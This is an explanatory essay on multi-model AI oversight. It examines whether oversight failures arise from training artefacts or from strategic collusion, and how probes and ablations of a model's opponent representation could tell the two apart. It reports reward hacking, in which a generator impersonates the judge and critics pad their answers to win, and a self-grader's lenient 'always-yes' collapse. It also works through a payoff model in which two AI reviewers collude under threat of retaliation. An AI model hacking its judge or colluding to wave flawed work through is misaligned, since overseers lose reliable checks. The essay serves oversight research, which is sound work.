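# Probing and Ablating a Model's Representation of Its Opponent in Multi-Model Oversight

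## How oversight between models can fail, and what the test asks

In multi-model oversight, one AI model checks, attacks, debates or grades the output of another. Developers use it because human graders are slow and expensive, and because some outputs, such as a proof that runs to thousands of pages, are too hard for a person to judge alone. A second model can read the whole proof. But developers often train one or both models on the result of the checking, and training can reach a point where rewards continue even though the checking catches nothing. One proposed way to find the cause is to look inside a model for a representation of the other model, remove it, and see whether the failure goes away.

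The best-known arrangement is debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents see the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which is an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Debate was later tried with language models, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early positive result after previous attempts at training debaters had produced no significant gain.

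A prover–verifier game pairs a weak, trusted verifier with a strong, untrusted prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth. The prover therefore gains by helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and by cheating when it is no. The goal is a verifier that some prover can always convince when the correct answer is yes, and that no prover can convince when it is no. In a recent version, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), training alternates over several rounds between the verifier and the models that write the proofs.

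Another setup pairs a generator with a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. The generator solves a maths problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model with fixed weights judges by voting eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

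### Self-play and equilibrium

In Kenton and colleagues' system, a single network plays both generator and critic, under different prompts. This is self-play, which means training a model against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play had already produced impressive results in Go and chess. Irving and colleagues explain that part of its appeal is that the difficulty adjusts automatically. A beginner plays another beginner, and each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other.

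When this kind of training works, it moves towards an equilibrium. The standard kind is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Driving on the left is an equilibrium if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. Both are stable even if one is better than the other, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't show that the outcome is good.

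Anil and colleagues give a simple example of a bad equilibrium, in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages and guesses from the problem alone. The prover then gains nothing by writing better proofs, and the verifier gains nothing by reading them as long as they are worthless, so neither side can fix the problem alone. Anil and colleagues studied eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the problem. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees a reliable way of checking proofs in only two of them.

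A degenerate equilibrium is a stable outcome of training in which both models score well, or stop improving, while the oversight is useless. "Stable" is looser here than Nash's condition because it requires only that the training algorithm has stopped changing the models, even if a cleverer player could still find a change that would improve its score.

### Oversight that has stopped working

In the crudest case, the critic approves everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Cohere to follow instructions and had the same network grade its own answers against a checklist. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". A shared network can raise its reward by writing better answers or by grading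 more leniently, and ordinary training does not favor either. A control supports this explanation. When the starting model served as a separate verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start.

Giving the verifier separate weights from the solver does not entirely remove its incentive to be lenient. *Sci-CoE* (2026) argues that a verifier rewarded for agreeing with solutions can drift towards trivial checks, such as whether the answer has the right format, which nearly every solution passes. The solver then receives high reward but no information about whether its solutions are correct. This is a claim about what the objective permits, not a report of an observed collapse.

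*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports one such failure. In its self-play loop, a proposer writes small Python programs and a solver predicts what each program prints. In some runs, the solver answered each problem sixteen times, and each answer's reward depended on how many of the sixteen matched it. Once all sixteen agree, the reward is at its maximum and the training signal vanishes, even if the answer is wrong. When both roles ran without ground truth, accuracy fell from about 14% before training to 0.7%. With the same rewards, accuracy reached 67% when a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

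A grader that never changes is vulnerable in a different way. When Kenton and colleagues removed the critic and trained the generator against the fixed judge alone, reward rose while accuracy fell. The generator had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Restoring the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose modestly, by about two percentage points, but accuracy then stayed near that peak.

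The critic is not enough by itself. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing very long answers, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also lists judge exploitation as an open problem.

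Irving and colleagues described a subtler failure in 2018. They hoped that training would be stable around honest play, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge there. In the bad cycle they imagined, both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. Then one debater goes back to lying and wins for a while. The middle of this cycle would look like an equilibrium, with two honest debaters winning equally often, even though the oversight mechanism no longer worked. They suggested a pool of opponents from different stages of training as a partial remedy, with no guarantee that it would work.

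So far the evidence does not show this cycle. Kenton and colleagues pitted generators and critics from neighbouring training checkpoints against each other. Both sides improved, then levelled off around 40% of the way through the run, without clear cycling. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were forgetting how to attack. However, this is only one set of experiments, all on mathematics, and comparing neighbouring checkpoints could miss a slow cycle.

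### Artefact or collusion

Failures like these could be either optimisation artefacts or strategic collusion. An optimisation artefact is a degenerate equilibrium that the training procedure itself produces through flat rewards, poor exploration or lost diversity. Neither model's behaviour depends on the other model. In strategic collusion, the equilibrium persists because each model's behaviour depends on what the other does or is expected to do.

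Two models that grade each other's work might pass everything for either of two reasons. Each may have drifted towards "pass" because passing was rewarded, and would now pass any work from anyone. Or each may pass the other's work only as long as the other does the same, and a harsh grade would bring harsh grades in return. The logs would be identical in both cases. Collusion requires a reward that the models can share, which is one reason Irving and colleagues wanted debate to be a zero-sum game. They warned that a bonus for joint honesty would let the debaters coordinate on lies that sound consistent.

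The collapses above look like artefacts of training, and none of them required one model to anticipate another. Pu and colleagues reproduced the agreement failure in a simplified language with no ambiguous outputs, and attribute it to optimisation dynamics. Loss of diversity is also well documented. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's outputs become less varied during self-play, and that this happens more slowly when the proposer does not train.

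Economists have had the same argument about pricing software. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, and the prices ended up well above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both prices climbed back. This looks like the punishment and forgiveness that hold a cartel together. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) contrasts such "genuine" collusion with the "spurious" kind that arises in programs with no memory of past prices, and lists low exploration as one cause of the spurious kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces high prices to linked learning errors. The programs are slow to learn the value of competing, so joint collusion looks better than it is.

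*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) re-examined the supposed punishment in 1,024 pairs of programs that were trained and then frozen. The paper reproduced the original pattern: after a forced price cut, both programs returned to their earlier pricing in 98.2% of pairs. But a forced price increase, which gives the other program nothing to punish, provoked the same reaction in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pricing from every possible starting point, so they would have done so after any disturbance. The best available deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average, so the "punishment" did not deter it. The programs had simply never tried it. When faced with an opponent that did punish, they undercut it anyway and took the permanent loss.

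The result shows that an artefact can look convincingly like a strategy when behaviour is the only evidence. It can't be used to estimate how often language models collude, because these programs are lookup tables covering 225 situations, and a language model has far more capacity to represent its opponent.

The difference matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A developer fixes an artefact by repairing the training, through more exploration, better rewards or cleaner data. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that more trial and error can sometimes counteract seemingly collusive outcomes among simple learners. Pu and colleagues needed only the filter, while Dash and colleagues added correctly labelled grading examples, repeated votes and a penalty on lenient grading. Their self-grading model then reached 77.0%, but this was after 100 steps, compared with 400 in the collapsed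 run, which makes the fix look somewhat better than it is.

If the problem is collusion, better exploration might just help the models find the arrangement sooner. The natural remedy is to separate them by training the critic apart from the generator, rotating critics, or drawing them from different model families, so that no pair has a shared history to rely on. Separation costs more, and it wouldn't help if the problem were instead an artefact that any new pair would learn again from the same rewards.

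Separating two models may stop them from coordinating, but that does not establish that they were colluding. In a pricing experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired frozen programs from independent runs, and coordination fell by 80%, even though they had found no punishment scheme for the re-pairing to disrupt. The programs had adapted to each other, which does not require collusion. The effect of separation also may not last. In the original pricing experiment, where the programs kept learning after they were re-paired, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered.

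### The test in its simple form

The *opponent* here is the other model in the arrangement, whether or not its interests conflict with those of the model being studied. An opponent representation is information about the opponent in the studied model's activations, the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers can search for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations. They can remove it by ablation, which deletes the relevant component so that later layers cannot use it.

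The simple form of the test is to remove a model's representation of its opponent and see whether behaviour changes. If two models are colluding, each must have such a representation and use it, so removing it should break the equilibrium. The critic that passed everything should start to object again, or at least behave differently. If the failure is an artefact, the behaviour doesn't depend on that representation, and removing it should change nothing.

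"Opponent representation" covers three things that an experimenter has to look for separately:

- **Identity** is who the opponent is. A critic's activations might differ according to whether a solution came from a copy of itself or from another developer's model.
- **Policy** is the opponent's rule for acting. The activations might encode that this generator backs down whenever a critic challenges a calculation.
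- **Likely response** is what the opponent will do next. Before the critic writes a word, its activations might already indicate whether an objection will draw a concession or a furious rebuttal.

A critic can collude using either of these without the other. A critic that is lenient towards its own copies only needs to recognize them. One that holds back to avoid retaliation needs some expectation of how the other model will respond, but could have that without identifying the model. An experiment that removes only the representation of identity could leave the second kind of collusion fully intact.

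Even with the right target, the simple form of the test needs correction before anyone relies on it. Finding a representation of the opponent is not evidence of collusion, because an honest critic also does better by anticipating the rebuttal, and the prompt for Kenton and colleagues' generator warns that an opponent will scrutinise every step. A null result does not rule out collusion either, since training may have turned a collusive response into a fixed habit that no longer uses any representation of the opponent.

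## What a linear probe and an ablation can show

Finding a representation with a linear probe and removing it by ablation are both standard techniques, and researchers have spent years documenting the ways each one misleads. Most of that work studies representations of grammar, gender or board positions, but the same mathematics applies to representations of opponents.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a critic's activations contain the generator's likely response. Will it concede when challenged, or argue? She runs the critic on several thousand solutions and saves the activations h at one layer, at the last word before the critic begins its reply. Then she lets each exchange continue and labels the saved vector by what the generator actually did. On most of these examples she fits a linear probe:

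f(h) = Wh + b

Here W holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "will concede". With more than two labels, W has one row per label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. Fitting changes only W and b, while the critic stays frozen. The probe is judged by its performance on examples held out from fitting.

Accuracy alone can make a probe look better than it is. If the generator concedes 90% of the time, a probe that ignores h and always predicts concession is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore compare accuracy with the share of the most common label, or report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random concession above a random argument. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of labels, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

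### Whether the probe did the work

A high probe score shows that a linear formula can extract the property from the activations, but not that the critic worked the property out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

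Their remedy is a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kind of probe on random tags. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so accuracy on them measures how well the probe memorises words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. The network's extra tenth of a point on the real task therefore means little. The linear probe also memorises a lot, as its 71.2% on the random tags shows.

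Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probe accuracy on real tags was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. A researcher who chooses which layer to ablate by accuracy alone might choose the one where word identity is easiest to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same tag in the control task, so the two tasks may be too different for a fair comparison.

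A better control scrambles the labels but keeps the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had picked up more than position. The same control would work for the critic. If generators concede more often late in a debate, comparing the real probe with a control whose labels are shuffled within each turn would show whether the probe has learned anything beyond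 the turn number.

Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that the answer was already in the text. A generator that writes "I may have made a mistake here" is probably about to concede, and a simple word counter could predict that. The researcher should also fit a probe to the raw input, as Sobotka and colleagues do for language models playing games, and count only the improvement over that baseline as a sign that the critic computed something.

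The split between training and test examples also matters. If the same five generators appear in both, the probe can identify each one by its style and base its prediction on how often that generator concedes. Testing on generators left out of training removes this shortcut. A probe for identity can't be tested this way, because it can only predict identities it was trained on. The researcher can instead paraphrase every solution and check whether the probe still identifies which generator wrote it.

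### What differs between the groups

A linear probe learns whatever differs between its two training groups, regardless of what the researcher calls the difference. Suppose she calls one group "copies of the critic" and the other "strangers". If the copies also write longer solutions and make fewer mistakes, the probe may detect length or correctness instead. If one group comes from prompts that tell the model to collude, the probe may detect the instruction rather than any decision to collude.

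Even a carefully designed experiment can easily change two things at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment on how models explain answers after seeing a cue, such as an expert's stated opinion. The experimenters kept the answer fixed and changed which option the cue named, but this also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the two. An oversight experiment that replaces a friendly generator with a hostile one has the same flaw if the hostile one is also wrong more often.

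The fix is to match the groups on everything except the property of interest. Researchers can show the critic the same solution twice with a different stated author each time, or select solutions so that copies and strangers are correct equally often. Matching is tedious and never quite complete, but it helps more than a more powerful probe, which would only detect the unwanted difference better.

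### Choosing the label

A poor choice of label can also make a representation look absent when it is there. A clear case is OthelloGPT, a small language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, with no board in its input. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

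*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With the old labels, a linear probe reached at most 75.0% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game. With the new labels, it reached 99.6%. A non-linear probe had reached 98.7% with the old labels, so the network's activations contained the information even when the linear probe scored poorly.

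A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The first can be written as +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and the second as +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ, so its colour is their product, and no weighted sum of them can separate black from white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies and suggests that the network would label discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent because the rules for a legal move depend only on that distinction.

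Nanda and colleagues then showed that the network uses this information. They pushed its activations along the probe's directions to flip a disc's ownership, and checked the predicted moves against the edited board. Errors fell from 2.72 per board without the edit to 0.10 with it.

So a linear probe on the critic could fail with the label "written by model A" but succeed with "written by a copy of me". Until the researcher has tried the other plausible labels, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the critic doesn't represent its opponent. Each label she tries adds another chance of a fluke, so she needs to test the one she settles on with fresh data.

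In the Othello result, "opponent's disc" is a fact about the board. The result is not evidence that a network models its opponent's thinking, because the training games consisted of random legal moves and there was no strategy to anticipate.

### Removing a direction

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they removed that information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on the property.

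The simplest way to remove a property is directional ablation. Take a unit vector v, meaning a vector of length 1, that points along the property's direction, such as the probe's weights divided by their length. The ablated activations are:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. Let h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then v·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08, 0), which leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08, 2). Since v·h' = 0, a probe that reads only the direction v gets no information from h'.

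But suppose the third coordinate also records the generator's likely response, with 2 for "will concede" and −2 for "will argue". The ablation leaves that coordinate unchanged, so a new probe would recover the response from h', and the critic's later layers could still use it. If the critic's verdicts stayed the same, the researcher might conclude that the critic never used the information, when it had used the copy in the third coordinate.

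Mean ablation sets the component along v to its average over many inputs instead of to zero. If v·h averages 2, the result is h' + 2v = (2.64, 0.52, 2). The vector no longer varies along v from case to case, but it stays closer than under directional ablation to the values that later layers normally receive. In this example, the second coordinate stays positive, whereas directional ablation made it negative. Neither method removes the copy in the third coordinate.

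### Erasing every linear copy

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes copies of a property by repeating the projection. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, notes that one projection is rarely enough because several directions can each partly reveal the same property. INLP fits a probe, projects the activations to remove the probe's directions, and repeats this on what remains until no new probe does better than guessing. The complete eraser is the product of all the projections. In the example above, the first round could remove v and the second would find the third coordinate.

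Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing uses INLP to remove a property, then measures the change in behaviour. Its weakness is how much INLP removes. To erase fine-grained parts of speech from BERT, they had to delete 585 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting 585 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so removing that many directions would have caused much of the damage regardless of which ones they were.

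In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) later repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, random deletions did more harm than INLP's targeted ones, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those properties.

They got usable results from two more economical erasers. Mean projection takes its directions from the differences between each group's average and everyone else's, with one direction per label. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, comes from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear probe can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if every group has the same average activation vector. A linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so once the averages match, the probe has nothing to work with. The eraser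 that achieves this with the smallest average change to the activations is:

r(h) = h − M⁺PM(h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average μ. It then applies the whitening matrix M, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and M⁺ reverses the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts the result from h.

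For a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes a single direction that accounts for all the linear copies together. If the groups' averages differ both along v and in the third coordinate, LEACE equalises both. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from BERT, while INLP removed 360. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment, LEACE had a much smaller and much more believable effect than INLP. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 86.8%, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 93.7%.

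### How steering differs

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one: h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The Othello edits were steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses another steering experiment to argue that a model's internal features can have causal power. Researchers set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

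Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, while ablation tests whether existing behaviour depends on it. If a researcher steers the critic towards "the generator will retaliate" and the critic softens its objections, she has learned that the critic would respond to that belief, but not that the belief explains why it is already soft. The critic may have gradually come to approve everything without using that belief. An effect from steering at ten times the normal maximum is also weak evidence of what happens at ordinary strength.

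Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe a newer method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to remove a property from the activations and another to rebuild them with whatever value of that property the experimenter chooses. In the critic's activations, this could change "will argue" to "will concede" while leaving the rest alone. They tested the method on attributes such as gender, not on models in a game.

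### Copies that survive

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and non-linear ones can recover much more. In the Othello network, a linear probe could barely tell black from white, while a non-linear one recovered them almost perfectly. A critic's later layers are also non-linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them either. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can erase non-linear copies as well, but only if the network rebuilds the activations perfectly and the stripped version is fully independent of the property. Actual training only approximates these conditions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear reader without damaging the activations, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose.

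Whether a property looks removable can depend on the eraser. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase information about whether a model's answer was correct. An eraser that learns its projection in competition with a probe lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 in all five models. With INLP, a different eraser, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

The control is to train new probes, including non-linear ones, on the erased activations and test them on new data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that chance accuracy from a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE is not evidence of anything, because LEACE guarantees that result.

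They also prove that a property can pass the overall test and remain readable within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the solutions from the critic's own copies are correct, compared with 20% of those from strangers. After erasure, one remaining coordinate might have these values:

| Author | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the critic | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stranger | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

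The overall averages match, so LEACE has worked as intended. But among correct solutions alone, the coordinate still identifies the author perfectly. He et al. show that when authorship and correctness are associated, no eraser can remove the author's identity both overall and within the correct and incorrect groups while preserving linear information about correctness. They found that information remained within groups in all four vision models they tested on pairs of facial attributes, and the overall test became more misleading as the association between the attributes grew stronger.

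A critic has to judge whether a solution is correct, so the researcher should run her probes separately on correct and incorrect solutions. She can also use the LEACE variant from He and colleagues, which equalises the averages within each group, or balance the sample so that copies and strangers are right equally often.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation at one layer doesn't stop later layers from rebuilding the information. The generator's text is still in the critic's context, and later layers can read it again through attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier words. A model may also have another route to the same behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, OthelloGPT often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. They suspect it uses a simpler circuit when the board is nearly full, although editing the model's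 representation of the board still changed the moves. If a model has a backup like this, removing one route may change little even though the model normally uses it.

*LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing" to erase a concept from every layer. The researcher fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues through the last layer. If the researcher instead fitted every eraser on the original model, the later erasers would not match their inputs, because the first edit changes the activations that reach every later layer.

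In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech this way raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser, applied the same way, raised it to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage and notes that using only the older method would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Part of speech is a very broad property compared with "this generator backs down when challenged", and *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts.

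Researchers can check an ablation by probing every layer after it. If a probe can read the generator's likely response again three layers later, an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the critic needs that information.

### Activations outside their normal range

In the worked ablation, the second coordinate went from 1 to −1.08. If that coordinate never falls below zero in normal use, the ablation gives later layers an input unlike any they handled in training, and a change in behaviour may be due only to that unfamiliar input.

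Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can produce a false result. They built a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive for every natural input. They then applied ordinary steering, adding the difference between the average A and average B activations to those of the B inputs. Every B input flipped to A, but one flipped only because the third unit became active. When they moved the edited activations back into the range of genuine A inputs, the unit went inactive and that input no longer flipped.

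They also found that three widely used interventions on larger models all pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This doesn't invalidate every such experiment, because the change may not affect later layers. But it may also have an effect that appears only in a different context. In an extended version of their circuit, an edit that looked harmless for some inputs produced an unexpected third answer for others.

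A researcher can copy the component along v from a run in which the critic faced a different generator, which is safer than inventing a value. The edited activation may still be unnatural, because its parts can each occur naturally but never together, as with a very short person's height and a very heavy person's weight. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited activations lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. The researcher can also check for units that fire only after the edit.

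### Damage to other abilities

The direction for "will argue back" may overlap with directions the critic needs for mathematics. If so, removing it could change the verdicts just by making the critic worse at mathematics.

The usual control is to delete a random direction, but in a space with thousands of dimensions most random directions carry almost no signal. This makes the control easy to beat, and probably explains why random deletions did so little harm in the LEACE experiments. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a stricter control, a random erasure that matched the energy of the targeted one. It also checked whether erasing each concept affected only the tasks that should depend on it, and 8 of 11 checks passed. These erasures also used LEACE, so even a precise method can affect tasks that shouldn't depend on the erased concept.

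Erasing a real but irrelevant property is a harder test. If removing the topic of the maths problem changes the critic's verdicts as much as removing the generator's likely response, the effect is not specific to the opponent.

As a different check, Elazar and colleagues put the erased information back by attaching the correct labels to BERT's erased activations, then retrained the later part of the model. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other information too. The check can miss unrelated damage because the retraining can repair it.

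Finally, researchers should test the ablated model on tasks unrelated to the property. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which removes factual knowledge by editing a model's weights, tests the edited model on neighbouring topics and on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. For a critic, the neighbouring task is grading solutions with no opponent present. Suppose a critic that used to approve everything starts objecting after the ablation. If it objects to sound and flawed proofs at the same rate, it is still useless as a critic.

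## When an equilibrium depends on a model of the opponent

Suppose two models, A and B, review each other's work in every round. Each can report the flaws it finds or wave the work through, and their rewards depend on both choices:

| | B waves A's work through | B reports A's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **A waves B's work through** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A reports B's flaws** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

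In a single round, each model does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If B waves A's work through, A gets 5 for reporting B and 3 for waving B's work through. If B reports A, A gets 1 for reporting and 0 for waving B's work through. So both report and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if neither reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which oversight fails when the players "cooperate".

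Repetition can make that outcome stable. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. Suppose each model waves everything through until the other reports once, and then reports for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A model facing it can collude or betray:

Collude: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

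Betray: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that colluding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The threat is also credible, because once both models are reporting, a model that goes back to waving on its own gets 0 instead of 1.

At δ = 0.9, colluding is worth 30 and betraying a punisher is worth 14. But if B cannot punish and always waves everything through, A can report every round and collect 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. So A's only reason to keep waving is how B would respond to a betrayal.

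Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use a general form of this condition: the gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from punishment. Here the gain is 2, and the loss is 2 per round from the next round onwards, which adds up to 18 at δ = 0.9. Even an unreliable threat can therefore deter betrayal. If B carried out its permanent punishment after only one betrayal in nine, the expected loss would still be about 2, but an experimenter who forced 20 separate betrayals would see no reaction roughly one time in ten. A single round of mutual reporting is not quite enough to deter betrayal, because the betrayer loses 2 in the next round, which is worth only 1.8 now.

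All of this requires rewards to carry over between rounds. If training scores each round separately, δ is effectively 0 and the threat has no effect.

### What ablation changes while both models are waving

Suppose B's activations record whether A has ever reported, with s = 0 for "never" and s = 1 for "at least once". B waves when s = 0 and reports when s = 1. As long as both models wave everything through, s is 0 in every round. Mean ablation replaces s with its average, which is also 0, so it changes neither B's activations nor its verdicts, even though B's policy depends on A's behaviour.

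The dependence appears only when the experimenter forces A to report:

| | A has always waved | After a forced report by A |
|---|---|---|
| **B intact** | B waves | B reports for ever |
| **B with s ablated** | B waves | B waves |

Economists force deviations in pricing programs for the same reason.

Sivachandran and Paleja measure this kind of dependence with total variation distance. To compute it, they take the absolute difference between each action's probability after the opponent cooperates and its probability after the opponent defects, then halve the sum of these differences. The intact B reports with probability 0 after waving and 1 after a betrayal, so its distance is 1. The ablated B's distance is 0. They prove that, for two players with fixed decision rules, any threat that can sustain collusion keeps the distance above a positive minimum set by the payoffs and the discount factor.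 If the distance is zero, the policy contains no punishment. A large distance is less conclusive, because an honest reviewer also responds to what its opponent does.

The lack of variation also causes trouble before the ablation, because probes and erasers both need examples of each label. If A never reports, the researcher has no examples of s = 1 and can't locate the representation. She has to force some reports to find out what to ablate.

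Setting the component to zero instead can produce the opposite error. If B's activations encode "A has always waved" as 2, zero may be outside their normal range, and B might start reporting for that reason alone.

Copying in activations from a game against a different opponent can expose the dependence without a forced deviation, but only in some models. One type of agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) picks each move by simulating 15 rounds ahead with a learned model of the game. If a researcher copied in activations from a game against an opponent that never retaliates, this agent's estimate of the value of betrayal should rise, and it might betray at once. Another type of agent goes straight from the history to a move. Training may already have taught it that betrayal isn't worthwhile, and changing a prediction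 of retaliation would then matter only if the network still used that prediction. These are predictions, since Weis and colleagues did not edit either agent's activations.

### Ablation in a frozen model and ablation during training

In frozen ablation, the researcher fixes a model's weights and edits its activations to test whether the current policy uses a representation. She can also keep the ablation in place while one or both models continue to train, to test whether the equilibrium can last without that representation.

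The second test is closer to what "equilibrium" means. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would need to make that a model trained by debate is safe. Their first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, which they define over model weights or policies, not over strategies in individual debates. The equilibrium holds when neither debater can improve its expected payoff with a different policy. A transcript alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show what payoff either model could have received by playing differently.

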